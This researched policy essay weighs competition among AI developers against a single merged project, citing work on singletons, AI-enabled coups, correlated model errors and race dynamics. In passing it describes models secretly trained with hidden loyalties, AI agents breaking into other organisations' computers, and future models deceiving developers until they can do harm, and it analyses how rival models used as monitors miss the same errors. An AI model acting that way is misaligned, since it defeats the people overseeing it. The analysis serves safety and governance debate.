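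Specialists had argued for years that outside evaluators should see more than a finished model shortly before its release, but Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators employee-like access only after the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests just before release could not have caught the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed Anthropic's Dario Amodei within hours, which is strong evidence of imitation. But the midterm elections were 51 days away and members of Congress were demanding action. Berkowitz suggests that a public show of caution may have been the companies' only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Pressure from the attack, from rivals and from politicians was present in the same week, so nobody can tell from the timing alone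 how much each contributed.

Public incidents seem to best explain why companies acted in 2026, and imitation explains why Anthropic's closest rival chose the same remedy. Government pressure best explains how practices reach companies further behind. Three-quarters of the companies with safety frameworks published them after making a promise at a government summit, and four of the accord's six signatories had made no public pledge about evaluators on September 12. This pressure worked even without a law requiring companies to act, but it was more reliable at getting them to have a policy or an auditor than at ensuring that either was good.

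Anthropic's 14-day wait will be a better test of whether developers copy each other's safety practices, because no law requires it, it addresses a danger that has not yet caused a public accident, and any rival that adopts it will lose two weeks.

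## Would one developer be safer than several?

If rivals copy only part of one another's safety practices, another remedy is to end the competition between them. A country could merge its frontier developers into one project, or several countries could run one together. The people in charge could then spend as long as they wanted on safety. But they would also hold more power than any AI company has today, and nobody outside the project would have a comparable system to check theirs against.

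### The case for a single project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with one decision-making body at the top. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he explains that this body could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, as long as it could enforce its decisions and defeat any challenge. It could end arms races, because nobody could gain by ignoring it.

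Bostrom gave a further reason in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far the balls have been useful or mixed, but one could be a technology that lets a few people destroy a city with everyday materials. The peacefulness of most people would not help much then. Bostrom concludes that surviving such an invention would require very effective policing and global government. He doesn't claim that these would be good on balance, and he warns that a singleton's failure would be a failure for all of civilisation.

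A national AI project would not be a singleton while other countries had their own projects, but it could bring some of the same benefits. No domestic rival could overtake it, so it could wait for the results of slow tests. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that time matters even if AI systems do most of the safety research. A government would also have only one set of model weights and research secrets to guard.

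Supporters of a single project disagree about how it should use its freedom. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Also in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, and argued that companies could not protect their secrets from China without the government. By contrast, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. It would put safety first and be the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI.

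The American proposals are mainly about speed. A project founded to beat China might use its freedom from domestic rivals to go faster. It might also continue after its original reason no longer applied, as the Manhattan Project did.

### Races, secrets and power

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, is one of the few detailed attempts to weigh these arguments. It considers what would change if all Western AGI development came under one project.

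A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. How much safety this would add depends on the alternative, since governments could also slow several separate companies through regulation. A merger would also remove the reasons rivals have to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

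Merging American developers into one project could either lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. The United States might develop AI faster by pooling its computing power, and a longer lead would give it more time to pause later. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, even with a long lead.

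Forethought thinks a single project's secrets would be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their model weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A single project would therefore be safer even if its risk were twice that of any one company, or 20 percent. However, thieves who succeeded might get a more capable system. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect.

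Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any of several competitors, and fewer people outside it would have the skill or the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would fall further behind. It would also probably work very closely with the government, which would then be less able to act as an independent check. A law could require the project to share its systems and submit to oversight, but a later government could reverse it. A company's need for income is a more dependable reason to share its systems.

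Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, but it calls this very uncertain. The guess depends on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. Someone who put that chance at 50 percent could accept the rest of its reasoning and still prefer a merger, if it provided enough extra time.

Events since 2024 have made two of Forethought's assumptions look optimistic. It expected that governments could regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies, but two years later no American law limits how fast a company can develop AI. It also expected the US government to provide or require strong security for several developers, but Parrack wrote in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (October 2026) that frontier developers were still not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state. These failures somewhat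 strengthen the case for a merger, but they also cast doubt on whether the same government would set up a single project well.

### How could AI help a small group take power?

Seizing a state by force has always required other people's cooperation. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government and failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse.

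One person or a small group could use AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state could commission military and government AI systems that obey only one person. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and that model might pass its loyalty on to later models it helped build. Or a few people could keep the strongest system to themselves and use it to plan a takeover or break into military networks. The Decoder reports that Amodei has a related worry about autonomous weapons, that there would be too few "fingers on the button".

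Having several developers makes some of these plans harder to carry out. Researchers at a rival company might detect a hidden loyalty, and a company with competitors can't easily withhold its best system from customers for long. Rivals offer much less protection against a president who orders obedient systems from whichever company will supply them. Having more developers also puts more people in a position to attempt one of these plans.

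Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train their models to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. They also want more than one part of government to have access to strong systems. A single project could adopt all these safeguards, but it is unclear what would make it keep them if it became powerful enough to ignore its overseers.

A single project could also do lasting harm even with good intentions. The people who train the only advanced systems decide what those systems treat as acceptable. If those people were badly wrong about something, as most governments once were about slavery, no one else would have a comparable system to help challenge them. The project's own systems might help keep its views in place for a very long time.

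Some critics think depending on one all-powerful project would be wrong even if it never abused anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person chooses not to. By that standard, such a project would make everyone outside it unfree. A project with support from many countries and real public oversight would answer part of this objection, though winning that support takes time.

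### Would several AI systems protect people from each other?

If people lose control of advanced AI, the number of separate systems could matter more than the number of companies. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think several superintelligent systems would probably be safer than one. In their example, each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If there were only one system, there would be a 90 percent chance that it didn't share them, but if there were many, about a tenth would.

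Their argument assumes that a friendly system could protect people from the unfriendly ones. If one unfriendly system could cause a catastrophe on its own, adding systems would make a catastrophe more likely. The table shows both cases, assuming that each system's chance of being friendly is independent of the others.

| Chance that each system is aligned | Number of systems | At least one is aligned | All are aligned |
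|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 3 | 99.9% | 73% |

If three systems each have a 90 percent chance of siding with people, people are almost certain to have at least one ally, but the chance that at least one system is hostile is 27 percent. Which of these matters more depends on whether defence is easier than attack. If the systems shared a flaw, having three would make little difference. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could become casualties of a long conflict between AI systems.

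Several systems might not last, because the first one could disable the others. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first system succeeds if it can prepare an attack before the second can catch up and prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 3 and the second system is 15 days behind, the defence is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the second system is 60 days behind and an attack takes 6 days, the first system wins easily. Close competition therefore makes it harder for any one developer to overpower the rest, a benefit that the racing models leave out.

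Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to make defence easier. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over others, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software mathematically proved secure. If defence had the advantage, many people could have powerful AI without any one of them being able to ruin everyone. Buterin strongly opposes a single AI project. In each of nine polls he ran on social media, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it. The respondents were not a random sample, but the results suggest that a monopoly would meet resistance even if its purpose were safety.

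Buterin's plan depends on people installing the defences in time. Hospitals and power companies can take years to replace old software, while open-weight models may match the best closed ones at hacking within months. His plan is most convincing as something to do however many developers there are, but it doesn't by itself show that having many is safe today.

### Chernobyl, Lysenko and the American navy

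The Soviet Union gave single institutions control over whole fields of science and engineering, so its history is a test of what happens when outsiders can't correct those institutions.

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986 was an RBMK, a type that only the Soviet Union built. Its design had two dangerous features. The nuclear reaction could speed up when cooling water turned to steam. The control rods also had graphite sections at the end, so an emergency shutdown that pushed fully raised rods into the reactor could briefly increase its power before reducing it.

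Soviet engineers saw the second fault in 1983, in tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and on the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The designers told other plants and promised changes, but had not made them by 1986. According to a 1992 review by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, many of those involved seem to have thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Soviet officials had at first blamed the operators, and the advisory group had accepted much of that account.

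Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant helped to reveal the Chernobyl accident when they detected its fallout two days later, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. But they could not have found the reactor's design fault before the explosion by detecting fallout.

A lack of competing reactor companies does not by itself explain the Chernobyl disaster, because the United States had many and still had the accident at Three Mile Island. The two accidents differed in what happened afterwards. An American commission published its findings within months, and power companies began inspecting each other. At Chernobyl, the organisations that had designed and approved the reactor strongly influenced the official explanation of its failure.

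Trofim Lysenko's career shows how a single authority can protect a mistake for decades. Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on changes caused by their surroundings. Stalin supported him. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party had approved his report, and officials closed genetics laboratories and dismissed researchers across the country.

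Biologists in other countries went on studying genes and worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. Their results eventually made the Soviet position embarrassing, and some Soviet physicists sheltered geneticists in their own institutes. But Lysenko kept much of his influence until Nikita Khrushchev, who had also protected him, lost power in 1964. Like the Ming court that launched and then stopped its ocean voyages, the Soviet leadership could impose one view on the whole country, but scientists in rival countries preserved the knowledge that Soviet biologists later needed. If there had been only one government in the world, genetics might have taken much longer to recover.

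Single programmes can also be very safe. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from its start in the late 1940s until 1982, and the navy says its ships have never had a reactor accident. The Soviet navy's programme was just as centralised but had several reactor accidents. On the submarine K-19 in 1961, a cooling failure exposed the crew to radiation, and eight men died within weeks.

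The two navies were competing with each other, and neither had a domestic rival, so the number of programmes can't explain the difference. Rickover controlled design and training, stayed in charge for more than 30 years and answered to a civilian agency as well as to the navy. The Soviet navy hurried K-19 into service. A single AI project could copy Rickover's methods, but his engineers understood their reactors far better than anyone understands a frontier model. They could also learn from faults without risking a global catastrophe.

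### How much time does a lead over China buy?

A merger of American companies would not end the race with China. Amodei told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to say China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. According to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), his September essay made the same point and called for tighter export controls and better security so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

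On this view, the lead is a fixed amount of time to spend. Suppose an American developer is *L* months ahead and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If the developer slows to a fraction *p* of that speed, the lead runs out after *L*/(1 − *p*) months. It has then done *pL*/(1 − *p*) months' worth of work, so it has fallen behind its original schedule by

*L*/(1 − *p*) − *pL*/(1 − *p*) = *L* months.

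With a six-month lead, the developer can gain six months for safety, either by stopping for six months or by working at half speed for twelve.

Estimates of the lead are all short. Tests of open-weight models suggest it is three to seven months, depending on the skill. In June, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through too much regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks even a one-month delay to American releases could be a significant risk.

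But safety may need much more time. Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

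Sacks's objection is therefore strongest against a long American slowdown that China doesn't join, and weaker against ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates have asked for would reduce America's tenfold advantage in computing power by perhaps 1 to 2 percent, leaving it at about 9.8 to 1.

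### What does computing power change?

Parrack argues that the United States can slow down because its main advantage over China is its computing power, not its models' lead of a few months. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If so, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power.

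If Parrack is right, the fixed amount of time in the earlier calculation is too pessimistic. An American developer could cut research to about 29 percent of its computing power and still match a Chinese rival that used all of its own for research. The American developer could use the rest for safety, security and customers for as long as it kept its advantage in chips.

American companies are only a few months ahead despite their advantage, perhaps partly because Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently. Chinese developers can also learn from American models or steal secrets, and Parrack concedes that theft could wipe out the lead overnight. Copying means that the US would lose less of its lead by slowing down, since China would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes this argument for slowing American developers even before an international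 agreement.

The evidence on chips is consistent with Parrack's estimate, though the measures differ. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate, published in an Anthropic policy paper, that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. This understates the computing power of China's developers, because some use smuggled chips or rent computers abroad. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, so it has an interest in stressing how much they matter.

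Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States did not. If China merged three equal developers, the leading American company's computing advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and by the same square-root rule its research would be only about 1.1 times as fast. If both countries pooled everything, the American advantage would be 9 to 1 and American research would be about three times as fast. This is a serious argument for a merger, at least if the rule holds for such large differences and bureaucracy doesn't cancel out the gain.

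However, an advantage that large might frighten China into doing something drastic. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how the Chinese government would react, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to guarantee dominance. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a sudden shift in power could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were mistaken. They also note that outsiders can't count AI systems as they can count missiles. In their view, China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could push China into racing.

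*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's plan within two days. The plan called for eventual cooperation with China but also for denying it powerful chips and the machines to make them. Those controls may give the United States more time and a stronger negotiating position, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to see calls for safety as a way to hold their country back.

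### Designs between one and many

Governments don't have to choose between a monopoly and an open race. These are some of the options:

| Design | Race between companies at home | Who could expose a mistake? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | None | Its own staff, overseers and foreign rivals | Its leaders could abuse their power |
| Two or three licensed developers | Continues, unless licences limit speed | The other licence-holders | They could work together against the public |
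| A joint international project | None among members | Staff from different member states | Countries may not join, or may cheat |
| Many developers under one rule | Continues within limits | Rivals, customers and outside researchers | The rule may be weak |

A licensing system would let the government choose a few developers and withdraw a licence from any that were careless. As with banks, a valuable licence would give its owners something to lose. With only two or three developers to oversee, the government could also place many inspectors in each. But in Polborn's model, two is the most dangerous number of developers. The licensing agency might also become slow or serve the interests of the companies it licensed. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the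 offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules are.

Forethought suggests that a central project do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. It would then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would keep prices down and let more people use advanced AI. But all the companies would build on the same model, so their products might share its hidden flaws, and the central project could still favour some companies or cut them all off.

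A joint project that included both the United States and China would remove the most dangerous race. Each government would have staff inside the project, with every reason to watch the other's. But governments have found such arrangements very hard to agree on. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. It offered to give up its bombs only after the system of control was working, and the Soviet Union, which was building a bomb in secret, refused. AI would be even harder to control this way, because businesses use the same chips and models as armies. Amodei says an agreement with China would have to be easy to verify, or so narrow that cheating would not be disastrous.

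Putting many developers under a common rule would keep most of the benefits of having rivals. Forethought gives the example of a central body that must approve the training of any significantly more capable system. The main dispute is over who should run such a body. Hassabis has proposed an industry-wide standards organisation, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Altman has suggested an international body loosely modelled on the one that manages internet domain names, according to *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (The Next Web). Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would have a citizens' assembly decide, with members drawn from around the world and independent of companies and governments.

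A body that could stop any training run would also have great power, but it would be safer than a single developer in one important way, because it could block other people's systems without having an advanced system of its own to misuse. In a January 2025 essay, Buterin proposed spreading even this power, as a last resort if legal liability proved too weak. Large AI computers would need new digital signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. Each signature would work for all the machines or for none, so a government could not switch off its rivals' computers and keep its own running. For this to work, chipmakers would have to build the locks into their products before an emergency, and the United States and China would both have to accept that foreigners could turn off their most valuable computers.

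## Does AI meet the conditions under which competition helped?

Rival states corrected one another's mistakes best when a mistake mainly harmed those who made it, others could see the result, people and ideas could move, and there was time to copy. Two more conditions matter for AI. Rivals must make different mistakes, because a rival with the same fault offers nothing better to copy, and no developer should be able to end the competition by winning it. AI development meets most of these conditions when a mistake results in a flawed product, but few when it causes a catastrophe.

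### Recoverable and unrecoverable errors

An error is recoverable if people can still notice it and choose differently. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days, after users complained. Even a fatal error can be recoverable for society. After a plane crash, investigators can find the cause and airlines can fix it.

An unrecoverable error removes the people or institutions that would have corrected it. Human extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent loss of control over AI or a permanent dictatorship would also qualify. The theft of model weights is partly recoverable, since the developer can't get them back but others may be able to limit the damage.

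Competition corrects errors mainly by letting people compare developers. After an unrecoverable error, nobody can use the comparison. Rivals can help only before that point, by exposing smaller faults or stopping the disaster as it develops.

### Who bears the harm?

OpenAI's flattering update annoyed its own customers, so the company had a strong reason to fix it. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a different company, but people could trace it to OpenAI, which faced research delays and political trouble as a result. For harms of this size, courts and bad publicity can make a developer bear part of the consequences. They can't do so after an unrecoverable disaster, because there may be no courts left, or none with power over whoever is in control.

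### Do rival models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. In one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

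Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Since competition pushes every developer towards higher accuracy, it may also make their models' remaining mistakes more alike.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20 percent received none. The 20 firms therefore gave applicants about the same chance of getting at least one interview as five or six independent firms would have.

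Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss of independence directly. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The number of independent opinions they provided is roughly

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ],

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The most similar pair came from rivals, Anthropic and Google. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

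Comparing models in pairs can understate the chance that all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That 5.2 percent rate is about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs predicted, though it is based on only 17 shared failures.

Shared errors matter for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked whether it helps to take the second model from a different family, meaning a different line of related models. If the two models miss a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability

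*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose two models each miss 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same claim 4 percent of the time. Using one method, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. At those correlations, both would miss 8.2 percent and 9.8 percent of false claims, respectively. Making the second model more accurate helps more than choosing a less similar one. If it missed only 10 percent of false claims, both would miss 6.3 percent even at the higher correlation. In the study's tests, pairs from different families did slightly better than same-family pairs with one method and slightly worse with another.

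Errors overlap much less in some tasks. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of Buddhist texts from Pali, an ancient Indian language. It reports that at least one model made a major error in 150 passages, and that only one model did in 132 of them. But the study checked only the translations that differed most from human versions, so it may have missed some shared errors.

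Forecasting gave the opposite result. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation arises because a surprising event would mislead any forecaster. According to the paper, the rest may come from overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs.

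These studies used ordinary test questions and mostly older models, so we can't infer from them how likely two systems are to escape control in the same way. But agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, so at least one dangerous kind of behaviour is not limited to one developer.

### Can outsiders see the results?

Anyone can compare released models, and testers publish scores within days, but outsiders can't compare unreleased models this way. Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). In 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the leading international mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months (Acharya and Delaney, *The Hidden AI Frontier*).

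Competition gives developers a reason to keep such models to themselves. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that Astra let his team bring some plans forward by six months. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and four expected a public release.

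Safety can be another reason for secrecy. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control was growing dangerously fast. Some people at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently.

Keeping a model secret permanently would protect the public from misuse, but it would also prevent most of the people who might find a fault from using the model. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that no developer should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He thinks this would help developers improve alignment step by step. His rule would work well for faults that users can discover safely, but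 it would be much riskier for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since 90 days is also enough time for an attacker to use it.

Developers could disclose information about an internal model without releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report what the model can do, how they use it, what safeguards they have and who oversees it. They could give details that would help competitors or attackers to regulators instead of publishing them. Rivals would then learn less than they would from a release, but more than they do now.

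### Do people and ideas move?

Researchers move between AI companies easily. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 technical staff at ten AI companies. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind modern language models, left Google for OpenAI. Two days later, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) points out that such people bring judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments, neither of which rivals can get from published papers.

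Changing jobs also lets people object to an employer's choices. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised his old company for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). But Google DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months (Fortune, 2025). Pay limits movement too, because young companies struggle to match the cash the largest ones offer (Fortune, 2026). Critics of the leading companies may therefore find it easier to join another leader than to build an alternative.

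AI companies exchange staff quickly but increasingly keep their findings private, whereas Europe's Republic of Letters depended on open publication. Nolan writes that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers to stop competitors benefiting from them, and that the new rules made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in its products. A new hire may therefore know about a fault that the rest of the field can't read about.

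A customer who distrusts one AI developer can switch to another, but more importantly, nobody can move out of reach of a global catastrophe if a developer causes one.

### Is there time to copy?

French doctors and officials took about 50 years to accept smallpox inoculation, but AI developers copy each other's abilities in months. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Safety practices can take longer to spread. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

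The key factor is how much more capable the models become before a correction spreads. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but this is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

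Suppose rivals need six months to notice a fault, understand it and adopt a remedy. At twice the earlier pace, models would make what used to be a year's progress in those six months. At 1.4 times the earlier pace they would make about eight months' worth, and at 2.9 times more than 17 months' worth. By the time rivals adopt the remedy, developers might no longer use the kind of model it was designed for. AI could also speed up the search for remedies, which would partly offset the faster pace. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and people still have to agree on rules and put them into practice.

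### Could one developer end the contest?

Competition among China's Warring States ended in 221 BCE, when one of them, Qin, conquered the rest. No state conquered all of Europe. AI development currently looks more like Europe, since the leading developer changes often and open-weight models follow within months.

That could change if a lead in AI let a developer work faster than its rivals. A leader that starts three months ahead and works twice as fast as the next company would do 18 months of work, at its rival's pace, in nine months. The rival would do only nine months of work in that time, so the lead would grow from three months to twelve. If both companies worked twice as fast, the leader would stay ahead by the same amount of work.

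METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI, so the first step of such a process may have begun. However, Anthropic's rivals also use AI in their research, and public rankings don't show a runaway leader, although the rankings would be slow to show a leader that kept its best models secret.

### How the risks add up

If an error can't be corrected, more developers means more chances for somebody to make it. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster over the whole time it builds advanced AI. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* developers causes one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The other columns of the table show what happens if developers share some or all of their risk.

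| Developers | Independent causes | Half the risk from a shared flaw | All the risk from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.6% | 2% |

If the developers' risks are independent, five developers are as safe as one developer with a 2 percent risk only if rivalry cuts each one's risk to about 0.4 percent. Ten developers would each need to reach 0.2 percent. In Gan's model, where a year of safety research removes about 64 percent of the danger, the fivefold cut from 2 percent to 0.4 percent would take about 19 months of extra research.

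By this calculation, several developers can also be safer than one. If a single developer without critics became so careless that its risk rose to 9.6 percent, it would be no safer than five developers at 2 percent each. The result depends on how much rivalry changes each developer's behaviour, which nobody has measured for catastrophic risks.

When all the risk comes from one shared flaw, extra developers add no danger, but they also learn less from one another because none has a sound alternative to copy. Choi and colleagues point out that a firm can still learn about its own system by watching a similar one fail, but this warning is useful only if the first failure is small enough to survive. Different designs make it more likely that somebody has found a safe method, but they also create more separate ways to go wrong.

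### The survivor problem

We can't learn directly from history how often competition ends in extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each go through one dangerous technological race. For half of them the race carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, and for the other half the risk is 50 percent. On average, 495 of the first group and 250 of the second survive. Historians in all 745 surviving civilisations would find no past race that ended in extinction, whether the risk had been 1 percent or 50 percent.

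Survival is still some evidence of safety. About two-thirds of the survivors come from the low-risk group, which originally contained only half the civilisations. But the other third had only a 50% chance of surviving their race, and their records of past races would look just as reassuring as those of the low-risk group.

A milder version of the problem affects the history of Europe. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that the continent had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Anyone who judges competition by the states that remained will underestimate how dangerous it was for those that took part. Still, Europe's wars and persecutions left plenty of witnesses, so its history is a reasonable guide to mistakes that a society can survive, though a poor one to mistakes that it can't.

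### Can small failures and rival systems prevent large ones?

Most AI failures so far have been local, and people have learned from them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring and the leading companies invited evaluators inside. If dangerous abilities develop gradually, having more competing developers would create more risks but also more warnings, because everyone could learn from many small failures how to avoid a large one.

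Small failures help prevent large ones only if the two are similar and developers respond to the small ones. A researcher quoted by Mills fears that models much more intelligent than people could successfully deceive their developers, and that most of today's controls would then stop working. Such a model might behave well until it could do serious harm. Harmless failures by today's less capable models are therefore weak evidence of how later models will behave.

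Rival developers' systems might also detect or contain a disaster as it develops. In the example with five independent developers, if rivals stopped half of all disasters in time, the total risk would fall from 9.6 to 4.9 percent. Rivals would have to stop about 80 percent of disasters to bring the total risk down to the 2 percent of a single developer.

Shared errors make that harder. In the earlier example of two models that each miss 20 percent of false claims, the second model would catch 80 percent of what the first missed if their errors were independent. At the correlation Gorbett and colleagues found between model families, it would catch only about 59 percent. If rival systems stopped disasters at that rate, five developers would still have a total risk of about 4 percent. A catastrophe is very different from a false claim on a test, so these figures only illustrate how much correlation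 can matter.

Detection also requires access. A rival's system might detect an attack on a public network, but it can't monitor a model inside another company's data centre, where the most advanced models spend their first weeks or months. For monitoring there, companies would have to give a competitor's system access to some of their most secret work, or allow an independent body to run several developers' systems for this purpose.
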